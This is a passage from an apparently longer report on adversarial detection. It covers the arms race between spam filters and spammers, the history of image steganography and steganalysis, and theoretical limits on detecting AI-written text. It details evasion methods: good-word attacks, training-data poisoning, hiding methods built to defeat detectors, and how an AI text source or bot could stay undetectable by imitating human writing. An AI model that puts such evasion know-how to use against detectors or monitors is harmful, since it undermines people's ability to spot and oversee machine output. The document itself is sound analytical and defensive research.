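Spammers also hid words with HTML code, for example by splitting "free" with an invisible comment. This trick spread in 2003 and then slowly declined. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to detection, because SpamAssassin added rules for the trick in version 3.0. But the decline began at the end of 2003, and version 3.0 came out in June 2004, so something else must have started the decline, perhaps other filters.

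Whether a trick survived probably depended on how hard it was for spammers to give up. Writing a subject line in lower case is easy. But half of the ten most persistent techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern the greeting a computer sends when it connects to a mail server. A hijacked home computer often gives a bare numerical address or no proper domain name in that greeting, and spammers who depended on hijacked computers could not easily stop using them.

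Whole sets of rules aged quickly too. Version 3.2, released in January 2007 and fitted by its developers to the previous year's spam, matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of spam from 2006 but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. The detection rates that Guerra and colleagues give for four groups of messages imply that the content rules of the 2002 release flagged about 30% of the whole archive and those of the 2009 release about 87%. This comparison favours the 2009 release because its developers had already seen most of these kinds of spam. It also leaves out the filter's lists of known senders.

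Updating also made the filter miss some messages it had previously caught. The detection rate for one group of mostly older messages, 11% of the archive, fell from 33% under version 3.2 to zero under version 3.3. AI detectors can lose backward compatibility in the same way after an update.

Not all spam changed quickly. About 20% of messages in 2010 still belonged to a "classical" group that every release detected fairly well, possibly because some spammers kept using old software. Guerra and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,500 messages from 2004 that concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. The filter as a whole also held up better than its parts. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness stayed about the same over two years, although both the spam and the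 filter changed.

### The filter and the spammer as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game in which each side has costs and rewards. The filter is a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word a weight:

weight = ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)).

The filter adds up the weights of a message's features and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spam message's gap is the amount by which its total exceeds that threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the total by at least the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth.

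In one experiment, a spammer gained 20 units for each spam delivered and lost one for each word added to it, so it was worth adding up to about 20 words. The test data contained 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spams before the spammer added words and all 481 afterward.

Dalvi and colleagues then adjusted the filter to account for the spammer's disguises. For each message that looks innocent, the improved filter calculates which spams the spammer would have disguised to look like it, and adds their probability when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. It missed 93 spams and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail. This result is optimistic because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had been adjusted for the attack.

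When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns, they never reached a stable state. The spammer added innocent words, retraining made those words suspicious, and the spammer dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from the spam, the next retraining made them look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Real spammers also used tactics that the model left out. Kaspersky, a security company, singled out graphics as a distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. A filter that counts words cannot count those in a sales pitch sent as an image.

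### Innocent words, fresh labels and retraining

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer needs to add to get a message past a filter. They used 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which uses the same kind of word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters had a false positive rate of 10%, which is very high, although some of those errors came from users' mistaken labels.

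Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers were already doing it that an average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also cites the finding that random or common words were ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. Adding words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

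| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best public word list, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Thorough search with test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could send test messages could defeat it much more easily because it relied more heavily on a few strongly weighted words. A detector's accuracy on ordinary content is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand evasion.

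Retraining repaired both filters. Lowd and Meek let the spammer add up to 100 words to each message, which cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 more messages, including disguised spam, and copied these up to 100 times so that 500,000 older examples would not outweigh them. Afterwards, the amount of spam blocked was within 1.4% of its level before the attack. However, the disguised spam in the final test used the same word lists as the spam in the retraining data. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

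Filters that are retrained this often need a constant supply of correctly labelled mail. Graham had proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that people would label messages as they deleted them. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a standard test that presents messages in date order and, in one version, gives the filter the correct label immediately after each message. AI detectors lack such labels partly because a teacher can't recognise a machine-written essay as easily as an email user recognises spam.

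Attackers can also exploit the feedback that filters learn from. In experiments on SpamBayes, another open-source filter, attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words, so that it learned to treat legitimate mail as spam.

### Judging the sender as well as the message

By 2006, spam filters used more than a message's wording. *The Game Goes On* (Thomas and Samosseiko, 2006) lists methods that include blocking the addresses of known spam-sending computers and looking for the web links and phone numbers that spam advertised. A sender's reputation is useful to a filter because rewording the message doesn't change it.

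Hijacked computers made it harder to filter spam by the sender's reputation. In one 17-month record of spam reaching a single domain, most of these computers sent fewer than 100 messages, and about three quarters were active only once, for less than two minutes. Large mail providers have an advantage because they receive messages for millions of people and can see much more of each computer's activity than one domain can.

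Spammers could also pretend to be somebody else, because email did not originally verify the sender's address. Three standards address this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain has published.
- **DMARC** checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" address, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

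DKIM attaches a domain's signature to an email, much as some companies attach signed records of origin to media files. None of the three email authentication standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) can show whether a message is spam, since a spammer can register a domain and sign mail from it correctly. They do make it harder to impersonate a domain with a good reputation, and they let filters track a sender's behaviour by domain.

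For years many senders did not use email authentication standards, so a missing signature was weak evidence of spam. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep the share of their mail that users reported as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024. This figure does not measure the change in spam, because some unauthenticated mail was legitimate and some spam is authenticated.

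Google and Yahoo could impose the rules because businesses need to reach Gmail and Yahoo Mail users. A school or publisher that wants to detect AI-generated text has no comparable power over the companies that make generators.

### What a spam message earns

Spam is profitable even when almost nobody responds, because sending it costs almost nothing. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post. Most of the burden fell on recipients, since a million people who each spend one second deleting a message together lose about five weeks of one person's working time.

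Actual sales can be much rarer. In 2008 researchers in San Diego and Berkeley took control of part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and redirected the links in its pharmacy spam to a fake shop they ran. Nearly 350 million messages over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million.

With so few sales, a filter can hurt a spammer's business without being perfect. Suppose that a share *d* of the messages gets past filters, a share *r* of those leads to a sale, each sale earns *m*, and sending a message costs *c*. The average profit per message is

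*d* × *r* × *m* − *c*.

If filters improve from catching 90% of spam to catching 99%, *d* falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the spammer must send ten times as many messages to make the same number of sales. Graham hoped this would drive spammers out of business. But as long as *c* is close to zero, a spammer can respond by sending more, so better filters can lead to both cleaner inboxes and more spam traffic.

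Payments were another weak point for spammers. In 2011 researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks had handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a web address in minutes, but finding another willing bank is slower and more expensive. Fighting spam through banks doesn't require detecting any messages, but there is no obvious equivalent for stopping students from using chatbots to write essays.

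### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. Modern models make this easy and can also word the message differently for each recipient. That weakens filters that look for repeated text or clumsy phrasing.

The security company Barracuda, working with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI had generated 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025. The estimate comes from a detector whose developers assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, so it is uncertain how well the estimate accounts for text from newer generators. Barracuda's filter had caught every message in the sample, which indicates that machine-written text alone is not enough to get spam past the filter. But because the sample includes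 only caught messages, it can't be used to measure how much machine-written spam the filter missed.

Spam filters have an advantage over AI-text detectors because they do not have to determine who wrote a message. A fraudulent offer is unwanted whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model cannot improve the reputation of the server that sends it or the website it links to.

### Did the filters win?

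Opinions differ partly because people measure different things. ABC News' *Spam Mutates* quotes an analyst who said that a well-managed filter could make spam "a minor inconvenience". It also describes a user whose filters blocked about 95% of junk mail but who was getting more spam on his blog, so some of the problem had moved elsewhere. By contrast, Scientific American introduced an excerpt from Brunton's history *Spam* by describing scientists who had fought "a constantly losing battle".

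Filters kept email usable, but they did not stop people from sending spam. Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would be eradicated within two years, but it still made up roughly 70% of email in 2006, according to the Taipei Times (2006). Throughout, operators maintained the filters with new rules, new training data and evidence about senders, so the record gives no reason to expect the same results from a filter that is never updated.

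Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but outsiders cannot check this figure against the mail Gmail receives. They also cannot see how Google counts spam that both its filter and its users missed.

Published false positive rates can mislead even when the count of errors is correct. A member of Microsoft's anti-spam staff wrote in *Today is my six year mark* (2010) that "the industry cheats quite a bit" in its guarantees. A vendor might promise no more than one false positive per 25,000 messages. If there are ten spams for every legitimate message, only about 2,270 of those 25,000 are legitimate, so one error among them is a false positive rate of 0.04%, about eleven times the rate the guarantee appears to promise. The advertised figure also looks better as the vendor's customers receive more spam.

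## The record of steganalysis

Spam filters could still use information about the sender when a message's wording didn't identify it as spam. Steganalysts usually have only the file, and they have repeatedly had to replace detectors that new hiding methods defeated.

### Hiding a message in the lowest bits

Each pixel of a greyscale photograph is usually a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), stored as eight bits. Changing the last bit alters the brightness by one step, too little for anyone to see. Simple hiding programs of the 1990s therefore replaced the last bits of successive pixels with the bits of a message. The amount of hidden data is called the payload. With this method it is at most one bit per pixel, or 32 kilobytes in an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

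Overwriting the last bit can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but it can never turn 101 into 102. The brightness values therefore form fixed pairs. An encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros, so a full payload makes the two values in each pair almost equally common. In an untouched photograph they usually differ. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, which they had presented at a workshop in 1999, used a chi-square test to check for this. In its usual form, the test takes the counts *a* and *b* for each pair and calculates

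χ² = sum over all pairs of (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*).

The counts below are invented, and a real test would use up to 128 pairs.

| Pair of values | Counts, clean image | Adds to χ² | Counts, full payload | Adds to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 620 and 480 | 17.8 | 556 and 544 | 0.1 |
| 102 and 103 | 410 and 530 | 15.3 | 461 and 479 | 0.3 |
| 104 and 105 | 300 and 360 | 5.5 | 337 and 323 | 0.3 |
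| Total | | 38.6 | | 0.8 |

If a message filled the image, a total of 38.6 or more would occur about once in 50 million times, so the clean image almost certainly does not contain such a message. A total of 0.8 or more would occur 86% of the time, and in this test, unlike most statistical tests, a high probability is the suspicious result.

The test works best on programs that fill the pixels in order. If a program instead scatters a message over a random half of the pixels, the differences in the table shrink by about half. χ² then falls only to about 10, which is still higher than a full payload would produce.

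*Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) describes a way to detect messages hidden in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. The method flips pixel values within small groups and records whether each group becomes noisier or smoother. In an ordinary photograph, swapping 100 with 101 has about the same overall effect as swapping 101 with 102. Overwriting the lowest bits upsets that balance, and the method estimates the message's length from the size of the imbalance. From their experiments, Fridrich, Goljan and Du concluded that a message is safe from detection only up to 0.005 bits per pixel, or about 164 bytes in a 512 × 512 image.

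### F5 and its break

Westfeld had already designed a hiding method that his chi-square test could not detect. F5, which he presented in April 2001, works on JPEG files. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores each block as 64 rounded numbers, called coefficients, that describe its patterns. To hide a bit, F5 either leaves a coefficient alone or moves it one step closer to zero. This doesn't make the counts within pairs of values more equal, so the chi-square test doesn't detect the message. Westfeld reported that a message could take up more than 13% of the file.

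But moving coefficients towards zero leaves a trace of its own. Let *h*(*d*) be the number of coefficients of size *d* in the original image, ignoring the sign, and let β be the share of nonzero coefficients that F5 changes. Afterwards the number of size 1 is

*H*(1) = (1 − β) × *h*(1) + β × *h*(2).

An analyst can count *H*(1) but doesn't have the original image. Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea (2003), in *Steganalysis of JPEG Images*, found a way to estimate the original's counts. They decompressed the suspect file, cropped it by four pixels so that the new blocks wouldn't line up with the old ones, and compressed it again. The resulting picture looks almost the same, but most of the hidden message's effect on the counts is gone. If this picture has 1,000 coefficients of size 1 and 400 of size 2, and the suspect file has 880 of size 1, then 880 = 1,000 − 600β, so β is 0.2. The actual method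 also uses the count of zeros and picks the β that fits best.

They presented the attack at a workshop on 7–9 October 2002, according to DDE, their laboratory at Binghamton University. F5 had lasted about 18 months. Other methods of the time did no better. The same laboratory broke OutGuess, which Niels Provos had designed to preserve the overall counts of coefficients, in 2002, about a year after its publication. At the October 2002 workshop, Elke Franz presented another method built to withstand tests based on such counts. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, presented at the next workshop in 2004, describes how to break it and calls the pattern a "recurrent alternation" of better hiding methods and successful attacks.

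### HUGO and the BOSS contest

Later designers tried to preserve far more than a few counts. By 2009 a leading detector used 686 statistics about the differences between neighbouring pixels. Pevný, Filler and Bas responded directly in 2010 with HUGO, which hides data while disturbing a much larger set of such statistics as little as possible. *Steganalysis in high dimensions* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2011) gives the size of that set as about 10⁷.

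HUGO gives each pixel a cost ρ, which is high in smooth areas such as sky and low in grass or other busy texture. In the ideal version of such a scheme, each pixel changes with probability

e^(−λρ) / (1 + e^(−λρ)),

where λ is set so that all the changes together can carry the message. With λ = 1, a pixel that costs 0.5 changes 38% of the time and one that costs 5 changes 0.7% of the time. HUGO's designers reported that it could carry messages seven times as long as an older method at the same level of security.

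They then invited other researchers to break it. *Break Our Steganographic System* (Bas, Filler and Pevný, 2011) describes the resulting contest, BOSS. Contestants had to identify which of 1,000 images carried a message hidden by HUGO. About half did, each with a message of 13 kilobytes, or 0.4 bits per pixel. When the contest ended in January 2011, about seven months after HUGO's publication, the Binghamton team had won with 80.3% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. A detector that is wrong nearly 20% of the time is too unreliable to justify accusing anybody, but the result showed that a method advertised as highly undetectable left a usable trace at that payload.

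### Detectors that can be retrained

The attacks on lowest-bit hiding and F5 were specialised, each exploiting a side effect of one way of changing an image. DDE's download page offered separate programs for F5, JSteg and Invisible Secrets Pro. Specialised detectors need few or no training examples, can often estimate the message's length, and go on working for as long as anyone uses the method they target. But a designer who knows the side effect can avoid it, and then the analyst has to find a new one.

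Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, automated much of that discovery. Their method predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the residual. For example, three neighbouring pixels with values 100, 101 and 102 lie on a straight line, so the residual is 100 − 2 × 101 + 102 = 0. If hiding a bit changes the middle pixel to 102, the residual becomes −2. This filtering removes most of the scene and leaves the noise, where the message is. The method then rounds the residuals to a few values and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs. Repeating this with many filters gives 34,671 statistics in the full version.

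There are too many statistics for an analyst to choose among sensibly, so a classifier learns which ones matter from images with and without messages. It combines the votes of many simple classifiers, each trained on a random selection of the statistics. Fridrich and Kodovský tried the approach on HUGO and two other hiding methods. A year later, *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2013) used rich models to estimate the length of messages hidden by five methods, including plain lowest-bit replacement and an improved version of F5. Its system beat earlier estimators, including some specialised ones, across these methods. When a new hiding method appeared, an analyst who could run it to make examples could now retrain instead of starting again.

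Researchers then let neural networks choose the statistics as well. SRNet, which Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich published in 2018, learns its own filters from the pixels. Its early layers don't average neighbouring values, as networks that recognise objects routinely do, because averaging would wipe out the faint noise. Against S-UNIWARD, a successor to HUGO, SRNet had an error of about 10% at 0.4 bits per pixel. Rich models had an error of about 20% when S-UNIWARD came out, even though they were tested on larger images, which give a detector more evidence.

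| Hiding method | Published | Serious break | Time to break | Payload and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | April 2001 | October 2002 | 18 months | Various; message length estimated |
| OutGuess | 2001 | 2002 | About 1 year | Various; message length estimated |
| Franz's method | October 2002 | 2004 | Under 2 years | Various |
| HUGO | June 2010 | January 2011 | 7 months | 0.4 bits per pixel; 20% error |
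| S-UNIWARD | 2013–14 | 2018 | About 5 years | 0.4 bits per pixel; 10% error |

Whether the last interval shows progress for the hiders depends on what counts as a break. By the standard that researchers applied to HUGO, a 20% error at 0.4 bits per pixel, S-UNIWARD was already broken when it was introduced. A broken method can also still be hard to detect at some payloads. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* re-examined F5 in 2019, using varied images of the kind people post on social networks, and found that short messages were still hard to detect.

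The intervals between a detector and the hiding method that evaded it are more relevant to how long detectors last. The chi-square test had about 18 months before F5, and the 686 statistics of 2009 had about a year before HUGO. Rich models lasted much longer. New hiding methods raised their error rates within two years, but rich models remained a standard tool until neural networks overtook them around 2017. They lasted partly because they were a procedure for training detectors. A classifier trained on HUGO in 2012 was no more permanent than the chi-square test, but its owner could use the same procedure to train a new one.

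### Images from unfamiliar sources

A steganalysis detector retrained on the right hiding method can still lose accuracy if the images it checks come from sources absent from its training. The detector learns what normal noise looks like, and that depends on the camera, its light sensitivity setting, the software that processed the picture, any resizing and the JPEG quality. Analysts call this loss of accuracy "cover-source mismatch", where the "cover" is the innocent file in which someone hides a message.

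A change of camera can ruin a detector even if it still separates the two classes as well as before, as a made-up example shows. Suppose clean images from the training cameras get scores in a bell curve around 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and images with hidden messages get scores around 13, with the same spread. A threshold of 12.3 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 76%. If a noisier camera adds 2 points to every score, the gap between the classes and the AUC stay the same, but the false positive rate rises to 38%. If a camera instead takes 2 points off every score, the false positive rate is near zero, but the true positive rate falls to 10%.

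The source of the images makes a large difference even without a mismatch between training and test images. In 2010, Pevný, Bas and Fridrich tested the 686 statistics against a simple hiding method at 0.25 bits per pixel, training and testing within each image collection. The error was 0.8% on photographs that had previously been JPEG-compressed and 16.7% on scans of film. An error rate measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another. In BOSS, some of the test images came from a camera not in the training set, and Bas and colleagues name this mismatch as one of the contestants' main difficulties.

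Specialised detectors have this problem too. DDE's F5 program came with a warning that it did not yet correct for double compression, which happens when someone hides a message in a picture that was already a JPEG. In those cases, the cropping trick reconstructs the wrong original.

The obvious remedies are to train on more sources or to shift the detector's scores so that clean images from the new source have the correct average. In experiments with pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, simple corrections like these considerably reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. They also require images from the new source, which an investigator with one suspicious file may not have.

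Hiding methods can overfit in the same way. Designers tuned them for years on one public image collection, BOSSbase, which grew out of the contest. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) compared four modern methods on that collection and two other versions of it, and their ranking depended on which version was used.

### Out of the laboratory

By 2013 some leading researchers thought the field was no longer serving its purpose. In *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, Ker, Bas and colleagues (2013) wrote that most published results, including their own, held only "in laboratory conditions". In a typical experiment the analyst knew the hiding method, the payload and the source of the images, and half of the images carried a message. A real investigator may know none of these things, and almost none of the images will carry a message. Experiments also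 judged images one by one, while a real opponent sends many over time.

One later project used millions of Flickr images to look for detectors that raise at most one false alarm per million images. Standard classifiers did poorly, so the researchers changed the training to penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. Other researchers combined evidence across images. If a hidden message shifts each image's detector score by 0.3 standard deviations, the result from one image is inconclusive, but the average over 100 independent images shifts by 3 standard errors. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* found that pooling images helped detect short F5 messages.

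The most direct response was a new contest that Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas designed around the problems a forensic analyst faces and described in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*. It ran from 2018 to 2019 and used colour JPEGs from many cameras, processed in many ways. It also used several hiding methods and varied the payload from image to image. The organisers ranked detectors by the share of hidden messages they missed at a false-positive rate of 5%. The winning team, again from Binghamton, trained separate SRNet detectors for different JPEG qualities and missed about 25%.

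A TPR of 75% on such varied images was an advance, but it would not make the detector usable for mass screening. If 100 of 100,000 photographs carry a message, the detector finds 75 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 others, so about 1.5% of its flags are correct. The organisers also gave contestants information that an investigator would lack: the hiding methods, the raw photographs and the code that processed them. ALASKA therefore addressed the complaint about narrow image sets better than the complaint about unknown opponents.

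More than 1,000 teams entered a second ALASKA contest in 2020. Many of the best entries adapted networks already trained to recognise everyday objects, and these beat networks designed for steganalysis. As with CAPTCHAs, the advance came from work on a different problem.

### What carries over to AI images

Parts of the 2012 work have outlived the detectors for which it was developed. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a detector of AI-generated images that passes each picture through eight fixed noise filters from the rich models before a neural network examines it. It classified 88.5% of test images correctly, compared with 83.3% for a version trained without the filters. Removing any of the detector's other four groups of fixed measurements reduced accuracy slightly more than removing the filters did. The detector keeps the earlier idea of suppressing the scene to expose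 the noise, but not the thousands of counts or the voting classifiers.

Differences between steganalysis and the detection of generated images limit the comparison. A hidden message makes small changes to an existing image, while a generator produces the whole image, so traces can appear anywhere, including in the lighting or the anatomy. That should make generated images easier to detect. However, a steganalyst can hide a message in any photograph to get a pair of training images that differ only in that message. A generated image has no untouched original, so a classifier may learn accidental differences in subject, size or compression between its real and generated examples.

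Someone hiding a message can also escape a better detector by sending less. A larger image can safely hold more hidden data, but less in proportion to its size, a result known as the square-root law. AI generators have no equivalent of a smaller payload, although a person can use a generator to edit only part of a photograph.

Finally, hidden messages are presumably much rarer than AI images. At the ALASKA winner's error rates, almost all flags would be wrong if one photograph in 1,000 held a message, but 94% would be right on a platform where half of the images came from generators.

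## Mathematical limits on detection

Many of the detectors in the precedents failed because somebody found a specific weakness. A few theorems are more general and concern how accurate any detector could be, however well designed. That limit depends on how much human and machine output overlap.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much a generator's text differs from human text. For any set of possible texts, there is some probability that a person's text falls in the set and some probability that the generator's text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the generator produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

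The table shows an invented language with only four possible texts.

| Text | Share of human output | Share of machine output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

C and D together make up 70% of machine output and 30% of human output. No other set has a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.4. A detector that flags C and D has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%.

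### The bound on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to derive a limit on AUC. Whatever threshold a detector uses, it flags some set of texts. Its TPR is the machine's probability of producing a text in that set, and its FPR is the human probability. The gap between them can't exceed TV, so

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

AUC is also the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. The plot is a square with an area of 1. The highest possible curve starts at a height of TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. Above it lies a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives

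AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

The right-hand column matters more to a school or journal. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% only if the total variation distance between human and machine writing is at least 0.89, which means the two hardly overlap.

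Even the best possible detector may score below these upper bounds. In the four-text language, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.82 on the AUC, but the best possible ranking (D, C, B, A) achieves 0.75.

The theorem assumes that the detector judges one item at a time and that the human and machine probabilities are fixed. It assumes nothing about how the detector works, so it applies even to one that knows both sets of probabilities exactly and has unlimited computing power. Real detectors have neither advantage, so a high total variation distance (TV) doesn't guarantee a usable detector. For example, generators pick words using pseudorandom numbers, which in principle restricts them to a tiny share of all texts and puts TV close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that no detector could feasibly exploit this without knowing the number that started the sequence.

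### One post or a whole account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can read everything the account has posted. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between a bot's collection and a person's approaches 1 as the collection grows. This holds however small the TV for a single post is, unless it is exactly 0. According to their proof, a sufficient number of posts is

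*n* = ln(2 / (1 − AUC)) / TV².

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, a detector needs about 530 posts to reach an AUC of 0.99. Halving the TV quadruples that number. The proof wrongly assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper bound on AUC, but 530 posts are still enough, because a more direct calculation gives about 460.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 50% of a person's, and the posts don't otherwise differ. The TV for one post is then 0.1. Over 530 posts each, the phrase appears in about 318 of the bot's posts and about 265 of the person's, with a standard deviation of 11 or 12. The next table shows how often a detector that counts the phrase would catch the bot at an FPR of about 1%.

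| Posts available | Rule for flagging the account | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The post has the phrase, and a random draw with a 2% chance comes up | 1.2% |
| 50 | At least 34 posts have it | 16% |
| 200 | At least 117 posts have it | 69% |
| 530 | At least 293 posts have it | 99% |

Fewer posts are enough if the difference is more distinctive. If a phrase appeared in 10% of the bot's posts and never in a person's, the total variation distance would still be 0.1, but 44 posts would give a 99% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

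In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 on single texts to 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same source. If scores follow bell curves, adding a second independent text should raise the AUC only to about 0.81. Pairing probably helped in some other way too, perhaps by giving the classifier more training examples.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that samples are often scarce and not independent. A teacher can't ask a student for several more essays, sentences in one document are related, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to related samples and found that detection remains possible but needs more samples. The increase can be large. If every pair of posts on an account had a correlation of only 0.01, 530 posts would be equivalent to about 84 independent ones, and even an unlimited number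 would be equivalent to only 100.

### The same arithmetic in steganography

Steganographers had already defined undetectability in similar terms. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between innocent files and files that carry messages:

*D* = sum over all files of P(file | innocent) × ln(P(file | innocent) / P(file | message)).

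A method is perfectly secure if *D* is 0, which happens only when both kinds of file have the same probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(*D*/2), so if *D* is 0.02, TV is at most 0.1 and no detector's AUC can exceed 0.595. Cachin's model assumes that the analyst examines files without altering them. It also requires the true probabilities of innocent files, which nobody knows for photographs. By the same definition, a generator would be perfectly undetectable if it produced every text exactly as often as people do.

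The square-root law describes how much practical hiding methods, which are imperfect, can hide. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it a robust rule of thumb that an imperfect method's safe payload grows only with the square root of the size of the cover (the innocent file), whereas a perfect method's grows in proportion to the size. With an imperfect method, a cover four times as large can hold only twice as much at the same risk of detection, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates.

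If a method changes a share *β* of an image's *n* pixels, it shifts the analyst's statistics by an amount proportional to *βn*, while the natural variation in those statistics grows only with √*n*. To keep the risk of detection constant, the steganographer must hold *βn*/√*n* constant, so the number of changed pixels can grow only as √*n*. Long posting histories are revealing for the same reason, so a bot that posts four times as much must halve the TV of each post to remain equally hard to detect. The bot's operator needs a generator that writes more like a person to do this, whereas a steganographer only has to change a smaller share of the pixels.

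*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law with three hiding methods and four detection methods, and the results closely matched it. Proofs of the law need assumptions about the cover and how the hiding method changes it. Filler set out these assumptions in a doctoral dissertation, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) calls them fairly restrictive. Under other models of steganography, the safe payload grows in proportion to the cover's size, and researchers disagree about which models are realistic.

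### Are generators converging on human writing?

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues from the limits on detection that detectors will work only until models approximate human writing closely enough, and it describes that convergence as "the intended goal of LLM training". But the theorems don't establish that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will fall, or when it might. Sadasivan and colleagues state as an assumption that more advanced models will imitate human text more closely.

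Their evidence for the assumption is limited. They trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences whose true probabilities they knew, and TV was smaller for larger networks. They also compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ possible 300-token passages, far too many to count, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. TV again fell as the models got larger, but the grouping hides many differences, so the true TV could be much higher.

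Total variation distance (TV) is still hard to measure for real writing. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies how to estimate the TV between two language models by querying both, but nobody can query the human population in the same way. Researchers who study convergence therefore mostly compare style or detector scores.

GPT-2 is also a poor guide to modern chatbots because it is a base model, meaning its developers trained it only to predict text, which pushes a model towards human writing. Chatbot developers then add post-training, which rewards the model for following instructions and giving answers that people prefer. A model can do both without writing like a person.

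Several comparisons indicate that post-training moves models away from human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings. The base models' continuations were closer to human text, and nearly all detectors flagged the post-trained models' text more often. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports the same pattern for the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram on small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall.

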